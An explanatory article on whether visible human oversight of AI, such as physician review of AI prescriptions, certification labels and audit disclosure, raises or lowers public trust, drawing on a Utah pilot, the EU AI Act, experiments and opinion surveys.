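# Does visible human oversight raise or lower public trust in AI?

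## What is visible oversight, and how is trust in AI measured?

Visible oversight is any check on an AI system that the people affected by the system know about, whether or not the check works. A doctor who approves an AI's prescriptions is a visible check if the patients know about the doctor. Certification marks on software and published audits are also visible checks. Companies and lawmakers often present such checks as a way to win public trust in AI, and researchers have tested that idea with opinion polls and experiments. Their results can look contradictory, partly because they have studied different kinds of oversight and meant different things by trust.

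### A pilot in Utah

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment to adults. A patient pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with an app. Within about 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can choose only preapproved topical treatments. The patient does not visit a doctor. Doctors check the system's work, but they check less of it as the pilot goes on.

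For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which runs to about 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician reviews only a sample. Published accounts differ on the details. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), one physician approves each early prescription, second-stage reviews are daily, and the third stage has a weekly sample. The company, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), says two physicians independently approve each early prescription, second-stage reviews happen "at least weekly", and the later sample covers 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

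So two patients who read different articles could form different ideas of how closely doctors watch the same system. Oversight can directly change how much people trust a system only if they know about it. Two companies in Utah show how the oversight patients see can differ from the oversight that exists. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and how they fared, according to the state's AI policy director in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. This is oversight, but a patient could easily use the app without hearing of it. At Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, patients will later see a doctor's name on decisions that no doctor made. A physician must review the first 250 requests. In later phases the AI will decide alone, but a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber, Drug Topics (2026)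 reported.

### The kinds of visible oversight

The first stage of the Nolla pilot has a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can change, each AI output before it takes effect. In the later stages the human is "on the loop", meaning someone monitors the system and can step in, but outputs take effect without approval. The difference matters a lot to patients because a physician in the loop can stop a bad prescription, while one on the loop may find it after the patient has started using the cream.

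A certification label is a mark showing that an AI system met a set of criteria, usually as judged by an outside body. The Nolla pilot has no such label. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's permission is not an endorsement, and Nolla's advertising may not imply one. The agreement still allows factual statements, so Nolla can announce, as it has, that a state regulator authorised its pilot. A customer might well take that for a seal of approval, despite the agreement's terms.

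Audit disclosure means telling the public that an AI system has been examined, or what the examination found. For example, results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot became public in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that those physicians worked with Doctronic and that the state has since begun an independent review. The agreement with Nolla likewise lets the company share data with outside auditors vetted by the state. Their work will count as audit disclosure only if someone publishes it or announces that it took place.

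These forms often overlap. A company can advertise its human reviewers and publish how often they agree with the AI, and a label may certify that the reviewers exist. An experiment that describes a system with all of these features cannot show which one changed people's trust.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes uses in hiring, law enforcement and health care. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use and can disregard, override or stop them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, summarises the overseers' job as catching errors, discriminatory results and other outputs that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties are being phased in. Lawmakers originally set 2 August 2026 as the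 start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Act's consolidated text shows which date now applies. Recital 1 of the Act's preamble gives the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as a goal, and In-Mind's article infers that the drafters expected oversight to reduce risk and lower risk to build trust. Article 14 itself does not require anyone to tell a patient or a job applicant about the overseer, so a hospital could comply fully without making its oversight visible to patients.

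### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects them to go well. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, traces this definition to management research of the 1990s. One influential version from 1995 adds that the trusting person has only limited means to monitor or control the other party. This matters here because oversight is a form of monitoring. A patient who knows that a physician approves every prescription an AI makes has less need to trust the AI and more need to trust the physician.

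Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in a system that would justify trusting it, which researchers usually divide into ability, benevolence and integrity. People can distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one. If a study finds higher trust among people who have heard about a human reviewer, it does not show that the reviewer catches any errors, which has to be tested separately.

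Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI's advice, using the system or delegating a decision to it, whatever one feels about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as something an observer can record. The two often go together, but someone who cannot afford a dermatologist may use an acne app that they do not much trust. Irlenbusch, however, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control, as economists often do. An economist and a psychologist can therefore both report on "trust in AI" when one has counted choices and the other has averaged questionnaire answers.

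Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is. If reviewing physicians found that the acne system had started to make more mistakes, patients with calibrated trust would trust it less. High trust is therefore not a success in itself, and Irlenbusch warns against inferring that trust is calibrated just because people use a system. He also cautions that people who refuse an accurate system are not always irrational, since some object for reasons of dignity or personal agency, which better accuracy would not address.

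Appropriate reliance is the behavioural counterpart of calibrated trust. It means accepting an AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Measuring only how often people agree with the AI can miss both errors. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. One person follows it in exactly those 80 cases and makes no misjudgements. Another person also follows it 80 times, but makes 40 misjudgements by accepting all 20 pieces of wrong advice and rejecting 20 pieces of correct advice.

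### Trust in what?

In-Mind asks its readers which of two imaginary hospitals they would trust more. Both use the same AI tool, DocBot, to draw up treatment plans. One sends the plans straight to patients, while at the other, doctors review the plans and may change them.

Suppose a reader picks the second hospital. We learn a lot about the hospitals from that choice but very little about DocBot, which is the same in both. The reader could think less of DocBot after learning that the second hospital pays doctors to check it. Trust in the AI would then have fallen, while trust in the combination of the AI, its overseers and the institution had risen. A questionnaire has to make clear what people are being asked to trust, and in the Utah pilot there are at least five possibilities.

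| Object of trust | In the Utah pilot | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Nolla's prescribing software | How often do you think this system chooses the right treatment? |
| A single decision | One patient's prescription | Would you use the cream it prescribed for you? |
| The overseer | The reviewing physician | Would this physician notice a wrong prescription? |
| The operator | Nolla Health | Would this company put your health ahead of its sales? |
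| The supervising institution | Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Would the state stop the pilot if it went badly? |

Many questionnaires use looser wording, such as how much a person trusts "the use of AI" in medicine. Respondents can take that to mean any row of the table, and the researcher cannot tell which one they had in mind. The supervising institution can also send mixed signals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclaims any endorsement of Nolla, but on its public page for the other pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it refers to maintaining "the same safety and quality standards patients expect". A patient who trusts the state will probably read that as something close to a recommendation.

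### How researchers study it

The simplest method is an opinion poll. A pollster asks a sample of the population the same questions and reports, for example, what share of adults want a doctor to review AI prescriptions. If the sample is well drawn, this is the best way to learn how common an opinion is. But it is a poor way to learn how visible oversight affects trust, because everyone answers the same questions and nobody learns anything new about the oversight. It is also easy to approve of a safeguard when the question mentions no drawback, such as a longer wait.

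In a vignette experiment, people read randomly varied descriptions of a situation and rate it. Half the participants might read about an acne app, and the other half might read the same text with one more sentence: "A physician approves every prescription." Because participants are assigned at random, researchers can treat the difference between the two groups' average trust ratings as the effect of that sentence, within the limits of sampling error. Trust may rise because people learn that oversight exists (a reassurance effect) or fall because they infer that the system must be unreliable or dangerous (a warning effect). Both can occur in the same group, or even in the same person, and the average shows only their net effect. Another weakness is that the situation is imaginary, so a participant without acne risks nothing by giving the app a high rating.

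A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Participants might choose between two acne apps that differ at random in price, accuracy, physician review and state certification, then choose again between two new ones. The researcher calculates how often people pick apps with and without physician review, averaging over all the other features. If the figures are 58% and 42%, physician review adds 16 percentage points to an app's chance of being picked. Comparing this with the same calculation for accuracy shows how much accuracy people would give up for physician review. Polls rarely force such a trade-off, so they cannot measure it in this way. But participants in a conjoint experiment choose between whole services, so preferring the reviewed app does not show what they think of the AI inside it. They may also distrust both apps and pick the less bad one.

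Incentivised tasks measure reliance instead of stated trust. Participants earn more for better decisions, so careless answers cost them money. They usually answer a question, see an AI's advice and then answer again, which lets researchers distinguish people whom the advice persuaded from those who already agreed with it. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used this kind of step-by-step procedure. However, the participants are mostly people with no special expertise (novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies). They also decide for themselves whether to take the advice, while most of the public encounters AI oversight as people who live with someone else's decision, such as patients or job applicants.

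Irlenbusch makes a similar point about economic experiments in general. Laboratory and online studies isolate causes well, but their results may not carry over to ordinary life. Field experiments, run in real organisations with real customers or staff, are closer to ordinary life, though their results may hold only for the organisation and people studied.

Participants' expectations complicate all of these methods, especially when researchers study failures. A person who has heard that a physician checks every prescription expects fewer mistakes than a person who has heard nothing. An expectation violation is the gap people notice when a system performs worse or better than they were led to expect. The same error can produce a much larger violation in the person who heard about the physician.

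### Compared with what?

Whether oversight "raises trust" in an experiment depends heavily on what the comparison group reads. Researchers can compare an AI that has a human reviewer with at least three natural alternatives: an AI working alone, a human working alone, or an AI described with no mention of oversight.

The measured effect of oversight depends on what the reviewed AI is compared with. In an invented example, people rate their trust in an acne service from 1 to 7. They give 5.6 to a physician who works without AI and 4.9 to an AI whose prescriptions a physician approves. They give an AI 4.7 when they read nothing about oversight, and 3.8 when they read that no human reviews its prescriptions. Three researchers could correctly report different results from these ratings. One compares the reviewed AI with the unreviewed one and reports that oversight raises trust by 1.1 points.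 Another compares it with the physician and reports that people trust AI 0.7 points less, even with a doctor in charge. The third compares it with the AI described without any mention of oversight and finds a gain of 0.2 points, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a small sample.

Comparing the AI with a physician shows how much trust a clinic might lose by using AI at all, which has little to do with oversight. The comparison with an unsupervised AI is relevant to a clinic that is considering removing its reviewers and telling patients so. However, much of the 1.1-point difference may come from the unsupervised description lowering trust. Few people wonder whether a doctor sees their prescriptions, so telling them that no doctor does may alarm them more than telling them that one does would reassure them.

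A comparison with a version of the text that doesn't mention oversight comes closest to the experience of someone who uses an AI service and then learns that a human checks it. The result still depends on what people had assumed. If most readers already believe that a physician checks every prescription, saying so tells them nothing new, and their ratings will hardly change, however much they value the physician. Careful researchers therefore also ask participants who read the version without the mention what oversight they assumed.

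## Why might oversight reassure people, and why might it worry them?

A patient who learns that a doctor checks an AI's prescriptions knows that someone may catch its mistakes, but may also wonder why the AI needs checking. The patient can reasonably trust the prescription more because a doctor checks it, and still doubt the software that wrote it because it needs a doctor's check.

### What an overseer seems to offer

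In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons why policymakers might want a human involved in an automated decision. Some have little to do with the people the decision affects, such as preserving a job or slowing down a system that works too fast. Others could matter a great deal to a patient or a job applicant, most obviously that a human can catch errors.

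Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It flagged people, sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody monitored, and accused them of fraud. If they did not reply, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong, which is much lower but still very bad. The reviewers may have had different kinds of cases, so human review may not explain the whole difference. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every finding of fraud.

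An overseer may also notice facts about a person that the software was never given. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood is available for transfusion. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor familiar with the patient can correct it. According to In-Mind, people tend to believe that humans are better than machines at weighing individual circumstances and showing empathy. Oversight may also appeal to people for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Some people, particularly in Europe, believe that letting a machine decide an important matter treats a person as an object, and that involving a human shows respect whatever the outcome.

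Patients may assume that they can ask the doctor to explain a diagnosis, even if the doctor understands the software's reasoning no better than they do. They may also hope to change the doctor's mind. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found that people with a greater desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human reviewers to algorithmic ones. Lyons and colleagues argue that a human seems easier to influence, and so more likely to give a favourable result. An applicant with a weak case might well prefer a human reviewer for being open to persuasion rather than for being accurate.

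A human can also answer for the decision. If a doctor could lose a licence over a bad prescription, patients have a reason to expect the doctor to be careful, and they have someone to complain to or sue. But holding the doctor responsible makes sense only if the doctor has the time, information and authority to decide. Otherwise the doctor may be what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for results they could not affect.

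Even a human overseer who changes nothing may comfort people by making a new procedure look like an old one. In-Mind compares this to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays with a phone. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are "stand-ins", there to show that somebody did something in case the automation was faulty.

Only some of these reasons involve getting more decisions right. A person who trusts a reviewed decision more may expect fewer errors, or may like having someone to appeal to. All of the reasons are about the overseer, so none of them gives a patient grounds to think the AI itself makes fewer mistakes.

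### Oversight as evidence of doubt

People usually check what they doubt, so seeing a human oversee an AI system may worry them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses written submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, gives dignity and quality control as grounds for human review. It adds that a lack of trust in the algorithms may be behind the demand for it. If distrust leads people to appoint overseers, a patient who sees one can reasonably infer that somebody distrusted the system.

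It is harder to say whether the patient should then distrust the system too. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, modeled a similar inference, in which an employer knows something that the employee does not, such as how able the employee is, and the employee tries to infer it from how the employer treats them. If an employee's ability affects the employer's profits more when she delegates decisions than when she monitors closely, she will delegate more to the people she thinks highly of. Employees will then rightly take delegation as good news about themselves and close monitoring as bad news.

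Human oversight is evidence that an AI is unreliable only if whoever chose the oversight knows more about the AI than the public does, and is more likely to use oversight when the AI is worse. Economists call the second requirement a sorting condition. Either requirement can fail. A clinic that bought its software last week may know no more about the error rate than its patients do, so patients can learn little about the software from the clinic's decision to hire a reviewer. Or careful companies may both build better software and hire more reviewers, in which case the presence of a reviewer would suggest that the AI is better.

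Bénabou and Tirole mainly study how rewards and punishments can undermine people's own motivation. A prescribing program has no motivation to undermine, so only the inference about quality carries over from employees to software.

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested a similar inference about mobile phone radiation in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*. Precautions might raise trust in the people who manage a risk, or the public might take them as a cue that the risk is real. In one experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria read that an international commission considered the current exposure limits adequate. Those who also read about a precaution felt more threatened. In another experiment, with 84 participants, those who read about a proposal to involve residents in choosing sites for phone masts had less trust that public health was safe.

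The effects were small, as Wiedemann and Schütz acknowledge. Their texts were also a poor test of reassurance, because they mentioned a commission's recommendation, demands from local communities and authorities, and tighter limits in Switzerland, none of which gave the Austrian participants any new protection. A patient who is told that a doctor will review the AI's output, by contrast, is hearing about a safeguard that applies to them.

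A larger and more recent experiment gave milder results. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, gave 2,169 people in Germany and Greece basic information about phone radiation. One group also got simple advice on reducing their exposure. The advice did not make people more worried or less trusting of the authorities. It did raise their estimate of the risk to someone who takes no precautions, but not to someone who takes them. The equivalent for AI would be a patient who learns that a doctor checks the software's prescriptions and then considers the unchecked software riskier, but not the prescriptions the doctor has approved.

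Another group in that experiment read the advice with an explanation that precautions address risks that are possible but not established. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues had expected this to calm people, but the group perceived more risk than those who had read only the basic information. A company that explains at length why its overseer is merely a precaution could also make people perceive more risk.

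### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how reassurance and warning can combine. Suppose 1,000 AI systems write prescriptions. Of these, 700 are reliable and make errors in 2% of cases, while 300 are unreliable and make errors in 20%. Patients know these figures but cannot tell which kind of system they are using, so without other information they should expect an error rate of 7.4% (70% of 2% plus 30% of 20%).

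But the companies know which systems are unreliable, and they assign overseers to 80% of those and 40% of the reliable ones. That puts overseers on 240 unreliable systems and 280 reliable ones. A patient who learns that a system has an overseer should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that it is unreliable from 30% to 46% (240 out of 520). The AI's expected error rate also rises, from 7.4% to 10.3%.

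But the overseers also correct errors, and if they catch half the errors, the expected error rate of the final prescription is 5.2%. So the patient should now trust the AI less than before but trust the prescription more.

The result changes if the comparison is with systems that have no overseer. Only 60 of these 480 systems are unreliable, so a patient who knows that nobody checks the system should expect an error rate of 4.25%. The rate is higher for prescriptions with an overseer, at 5.2%, even though every overseer does useful work. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards because intensive care units take the sickest people.

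| What the patient knows | Probability that the AI is unreliable | Expected error rate of the AI | Expected error rate of the prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about oversight, and has not thought about it | 30% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| The company chose to assign an overseer | 46% | 10.3% | 5.2% |
| The company chose not to assign an overseer | 12.5% | 4.25% | 4.25% |
| The law requires an overseer for every system | 30% | 7.4% | 3.7% |

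To leave the patient better off, an overseer must catch more than 28% of errors if the comparison is with the 7.4% that the patient expected before thinking about oversight, and more than 59% if it is with a system that has no overseer.

For a patient who already suspects that there might be an overseer, the expected error rate of a prescription is 4.7%, the average over all 1,000 systems if overseers catch half of the errors in the systems they check. Confirmation that there is an overseer is then slightly bad news, because it raises the expected rate to 5.2%. For this patient too, overseers would have to catch 59% of errors for the confirmation to leave the expected rate unchanged.

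These results depend heavily on how selectively companies assign overseers. If 60% of unreliable systems and 50% of reliable ones have an overseer, the AI's expected error rate is 8.1% with an overseer and 6.6% without, and the overseer would make up the difference by catching 19% of errors. But if careful companies are the ones that hire overseers, so that 80% of reliable systems and only 40% of unreliable ones have one, learning that a system has an overseer lowers the AI's expected error rate from 7.4% to 5.2%, even without counting the errors the overseer catches.

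Real patients will not do this arithmetic. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could delegate decisions to AI systems, some of them bad. When they had no information about the quality of individual systems, they responded to the share of bad ones, but used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. The worked example is therefore a better guide to the direction of people's reactions than to their size. It also considers only errors. A patient who values an explanation or a chance to appeal might welcome an overseer who catches fewer errors than the break-even rate.

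### When the law requires an overseer

In this example, an overseer is a warning sign because companies choose which systems get one. If the law requires an overseer for all 1,000 systems, unreliable systems are no more likely to have one than reliable systems. The probability that the AI is unreliable then stays at 30%, and an overseer who catches half of the errors lowers the expected error rate of the prescription to 3.7%. Under such a law, any overseer who corrects more errors than they introduce is a reason for reassurance.

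An experiment on how people react to control by other people suggests the same thing. In *Legitimacy of Control*, Schnedler and Vadovic (2007) gave one participant 120 points. That person could pass some to a partner, who received double the amount. The partner could either insist on at least 10 points or leave the choice free. About 37% of givers gave less when the partner insisted on a minimum than when the partner didn't. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had earlier suggested that people react this way because control signals a lack of trust.

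In another version, there was a 50% chance that a computer program would replace the giver, and the program always gave as little as possible. The partner had to decide whether to insist without knowing whether the giver would be the person or the program. Insisting was now a sensible precaution against the program, and the share of givers who reacted by giving less fell to 9%. Almost all partners insisted in this version (32 out of 33, compared with 23 out of 33 before), and every giver expected it. Schnedler and Vadovic point out that control reveals less about the partner's expectations when people anticipate it. However, the givers were being checked themselves, and they might have resented that in a way that a patient would not resent a check on software.

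Laws rarely cover every system. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight only for high-risk uses. A patient who knows that these include health care can infer that lawmakers consider AI risky in medicine, but not that one hospital's system is worse than another's. A patient who has never heard of the Act may assume that the hospital appointed the overseer because of some problem. The law could also make people more suspicious of all medical AI if they conclude that lawmakers must have known of serious faults. In the worked example, that would mean raising the 30% for every system.

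Companies also choose what to tell people about their overseers, and Erlei and colleagues note that AI providers generally have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest. A company might advertise a distinguished specialist but not mention an overworked contractor. Patients who understand this will suspect the worst when a company describes its reviewers vaguely, even where the law requires it to have reviewers.

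### What experiments should find

If this account is right, experimental results should depend on whether researchers ask about trust in the AI or trust in the final decision. When a company has chosen to appoint an overseer, people should rate the AI's own accuracy no higher than before, and perhaps lower, unless they see the appointment as a sign of a careful company. Their trust in the final decision should rise more often than their rating of the AI's accuracy.

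The comparison group should matter too. Overseers should look best next to a system whose users have never thought about oversight. A more revealing test is to tell people that nobody checks a system because, on the signalling argument alone, they should take this as a sign that the company is confident. If they rate the unchecked system's decisions lowest, there are at least three possible explanations, and asking about the AI's own error rate can help separate them. People who think overseers catch most errors will still expect the unchecked AI to make fewer errors than the checked one. Those who think the company is careless will expect the unchecked AI to make more. Those who expect the same number from both are probably not drawing any inference from the oversight.

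People told that the law requires an overseer for every comparable system should lose less trust in the AI than people told that the company chose to appoint one. Researchers can test this by changing one sentence in a vignette, if they check that participants noticed that sentence.

The overseer's perceived competence should mainly affect trust in the decision. In-Mind's article gives a hypothetical in which DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and human doctors 80%, and raises the question of how often the doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones. A patient who knew those figures might expect a reviewing doctor to catch few errors, or even to overrule some correct diagnoses. Describing the doctor as a specialist with plenty of time for each case should increase trust in the diagnosis. It should do little to increase trust in DocBot, and could reduce that trust if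 patients conclude that only a bad system would need a specialist.

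## What do people say they want in opinion surveys?

Most people tell pollsters that they want a human involved when an organisation uses AI to make an important decision about someone. Many would keep AI out of such decisions altogether, even if a human oversaw it. But people who want human oversight won't necessarily trust AI more when they get it.

### Decisions about people

The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University, surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The survey covered five kinds of decision: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision in any of these cases without human supervision, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision,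 did not want AI used at all.

Only 34% would allow AI to help a human make hiring decisions, and 26% would allow it for parole. More people, at least 45%, say they oppose any use of AI in hiring, which includes software that leaves the decision to a recruiter. The researchers filled quotas from online panels rather than sampling at random, then weighted the answers to match the population. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but sampling problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between one in ten and one in two.

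Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 US adults about a legal right to deal with a real person. More than 73% wanted that right in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support spanned political parties and included the people with the most positive views of AI.

A benefits office could respect a right to deal with a person by having staff answer the phone while software decides every claim, so the right does not guarantee that a human takes part in the decisions.

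A few polls ask about AI's own abilities. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of Americans thought generative AI systems can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 28.9% thought they can operate in the public's best interest. Rutgers, also in 2026, put confidence in AI to act in the public interest at 46%. Differences in wording, answer scales and samples probably explain much of the gap, so a single percentage is weak evidence of how much Americans trust AI.

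### Health care

In March 2026 Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than a human. 81% preferred a combination of AI and a human, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, thought the result reflected "the lack of trust in AI that we see throughout the poll".

But someone who is sure that the AI is more accurate could sensibly give the same answer. Suppose that in 1,000 scans showing a tumour, the AI misses 50 and a radiologist misses 150. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same tumour only seven or eight times. A patient who wants doctors to follow up anything either one finds would therefore benefit a lot from having the less accurate radiologist as well, though there would be more false alarms. "Distrust" also seems too simple a description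 of the result, since 84% of respondents wanted AI to play some part. The contrast with the Rutgers figures suggests that people object less to AI looking for tumours than to AI deciding who gets treated first.

The Health Foundation, a British charity, surveyed 8,000 members of the UK public and 2,000 NHS staff in August and September 2025 for *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026). Among the public, 38% thought AI would improve the quality of care and 19% thought it would make care worse (Clinical Services Journal, *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*). About half (49%) said they would use a proposed AI "Doctor in Your Pocket" for non-urgent care, and 32% said they would not.

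The Health Foundation also asked people to choose between competing priorities, and they consistently put safety, human oversight and strong regulation ahead of speed or convenience. These answers are better evidence than answers to a question that mentions no drawback, because respondents had to give something up, if only hypothetically. Someone waiting in pain for a scan result might choose differently.

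*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combined the charity's polling with deliberative research, in which a small group discusses a subject at length before giving its views. The polling company Ipsos ran three workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026, with a total of 78 participants (*New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*). Participants largely supported AI in health care, but only with strong safeguards, and they considered both accuracy and human oversight essential. If they meant this literally, neither could replace the other. The sample is too small to give a reliable national percentage. Participants still wanted oversight after discussing it at length, though, so the demand is probably more than a reflex answer to a pollster.

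### News

The most detailed figures on human oversight come from journalism. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford has run a survey on generative AI every year since 2024. For *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. Respondents said how comfortable they were "using news produced in each of the following ways", ranging from entirely by AI to entirely by a human journalist. For *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), YouGov surveyed people between 14 August and 28 September 2026 and added Australia, Finland and Norway.

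| How the news is made | Comfortable, 2025 | Comfortable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% | 19% |
| Entirely by a human journalist | 62% | 67% |

In 2026, comfort was 7 points higher for AI news with human oversight than for AI news without it, but 48 points lower than for news made by humans. The fall from 21% to 19% is too small to interpret, since the Reuters researchers generally disregard differences of two points or less, and the countries in the survey had also changed. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the preference for human involvement appeared in every country and that people were especially uncomfortable with AI-made commentary and opinion.

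The 2025 survey had a fourth option, news made mostly by a human journalist with some help from AI, and 43% were comfortable with that. This was 22 points higher than for an AI with a human overseer, while adding an overseer to an AI working alone raised comfort by only 9 points. People seem to care more about who does most of the work than about whether somebody checks it. However, "some human oversight" is vague, and a respondent could picture an editor who rewrites half the article or one who glances at the headline.

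Comfort also depends heavily on the task. In a separate question, Simon and colleagues asked in 2025 about particular newsroom jobs, each described as done mostly by AI with some human oversight. Comfort ranged from 55% for correcting spelling and grammar to 19% for creating an artificial presenter or author. It was 33% for writing the text of an article, which is 12 points higher than for "news" made mostly by AI with some human oversight, though many people would take the two to mean much the same thing.

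These figures measure comfort, but some trade publications have reported them as measures of trust. *What the public wants*, an article on journalism.co.uk, describes the 62% as "trust for entirely human-made content", and MediaPost's *Leaning Into AI* reports that 21% of people "trust AI" when there is a human in the loop. A person could trust an AI-written football report to get the score right and still be uncomfortable that a journalist had lost work because of it.

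In another question in 2025, Simon and colleagues asked whether news produced mostly by AI with some human oversight would be more or less trustworthy than news produced entirely by a human journalist. The share who answered "less" was 19 percentage points higher than the share who answered "more". On balance, then, people expect AI news to be less trustworthy than a human journalist's work even with some human oversight. The result does not show whether oversight helps, because respondents did not rate the trustworthiness of AI news without it.

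### Other safeguards and who would run them

People support other safeguards as well as human review. Rutgers found that about three-quarters of US adults want organisations to say when they use AI to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and that 59% want strict regulation.

| Safeguard | Survey | Support among US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI and a human both read medical scans | Quinnipiac University | 81% |
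| Schools disclose when AI evaluates students | Rutgers | 77% |
| Employers disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants | Rutgers | 76% |
| Legal right to a human in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices | Johns Hopkins, in The Independent | over 73% |
| Strict regulation of AI | Rutgers | 59% |

The questions in this table offered different kinds of choices, so their results can't be ranked against each other. The question on regulation offered an attractive alternative, minimal regulation to promote innovation, which 25% chose. On disclosure, people could simply agree or disagree, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Support for disclosure might well have been lower if people had been asked to weigh it against cheaper loans or faster hiring.

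Fewer of these polls ask about independent testing, but a 2025 global study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG did. It asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries whether assurance mechanisms such as human oversight, accuracy monitoring and independent verification would make them more willing to trust an AI system, and large majorities said yes. The study comes closer than the other polls to asking how oversight affects trust. But respondents were predicting their own reactions, and few people would predict that an independent check would make them more suspicious, even if it would.

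Labels are harder to compare because the word can mean either a disclosure that AI was used or a certification. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 24% of people across nine countries remembered seeing a label in the previous week that said content was made with AI. Such a label only discloses the use of AI, so support for it is not evidence of support for certification.

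People may want editors to check AI output without believing that they do. Only 33% of people in the 2025 news survey thought that editors always or often check AI output before publishing it, ranging from 25% in the UK to 44% in Argentina. The figure was 57% among those who strongly trusted the news and 19% among those who strongly distrusted it. Simon and colleagues suggest that trust in the news at least partly shapes beliefs about oversight, rather than the reverse, since most people do not know what happens in newsrooms and those who are cynical about the media will doubt that anyone checks. A newspaper that tells readers its editors check AI output may therefore convince mainly those who already trusted it. Communication may still make some difference. In Denmark, where publishers have promoted their responsible use of AI, the share of people who believed that editors regularly check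 AI output rose by 6 points in a year.

AI companies would face similar suspicion if they offered to check their own systems. In a May poll of US adults by CBS News (2026), 78% thought that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power and 71% thought that they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% believed both. These people may find a company's software useful and still not want the company to inspect it. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) likewise describes distrust in Europe and the US of both the technology and the executives who promote it.

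It is less clear whom people would prefer as overseers. Strict regulation usually means government regulation, but Simon and colleagues found in the 2026 news survey that the public was pessimistic about how governments and politicians would use AI, and optimistic about its use by scientists and in health care. Those answers concern the use of AI, so they only hint at who would be a credible overseer. People might also doubt that technical experts would be strict enough, because experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), which collects data from many surveys, 84% of AI experts but only 44% of US adults expected AI to have a positive impact on medical care over the next 20 years.

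### What a request for oversight proves

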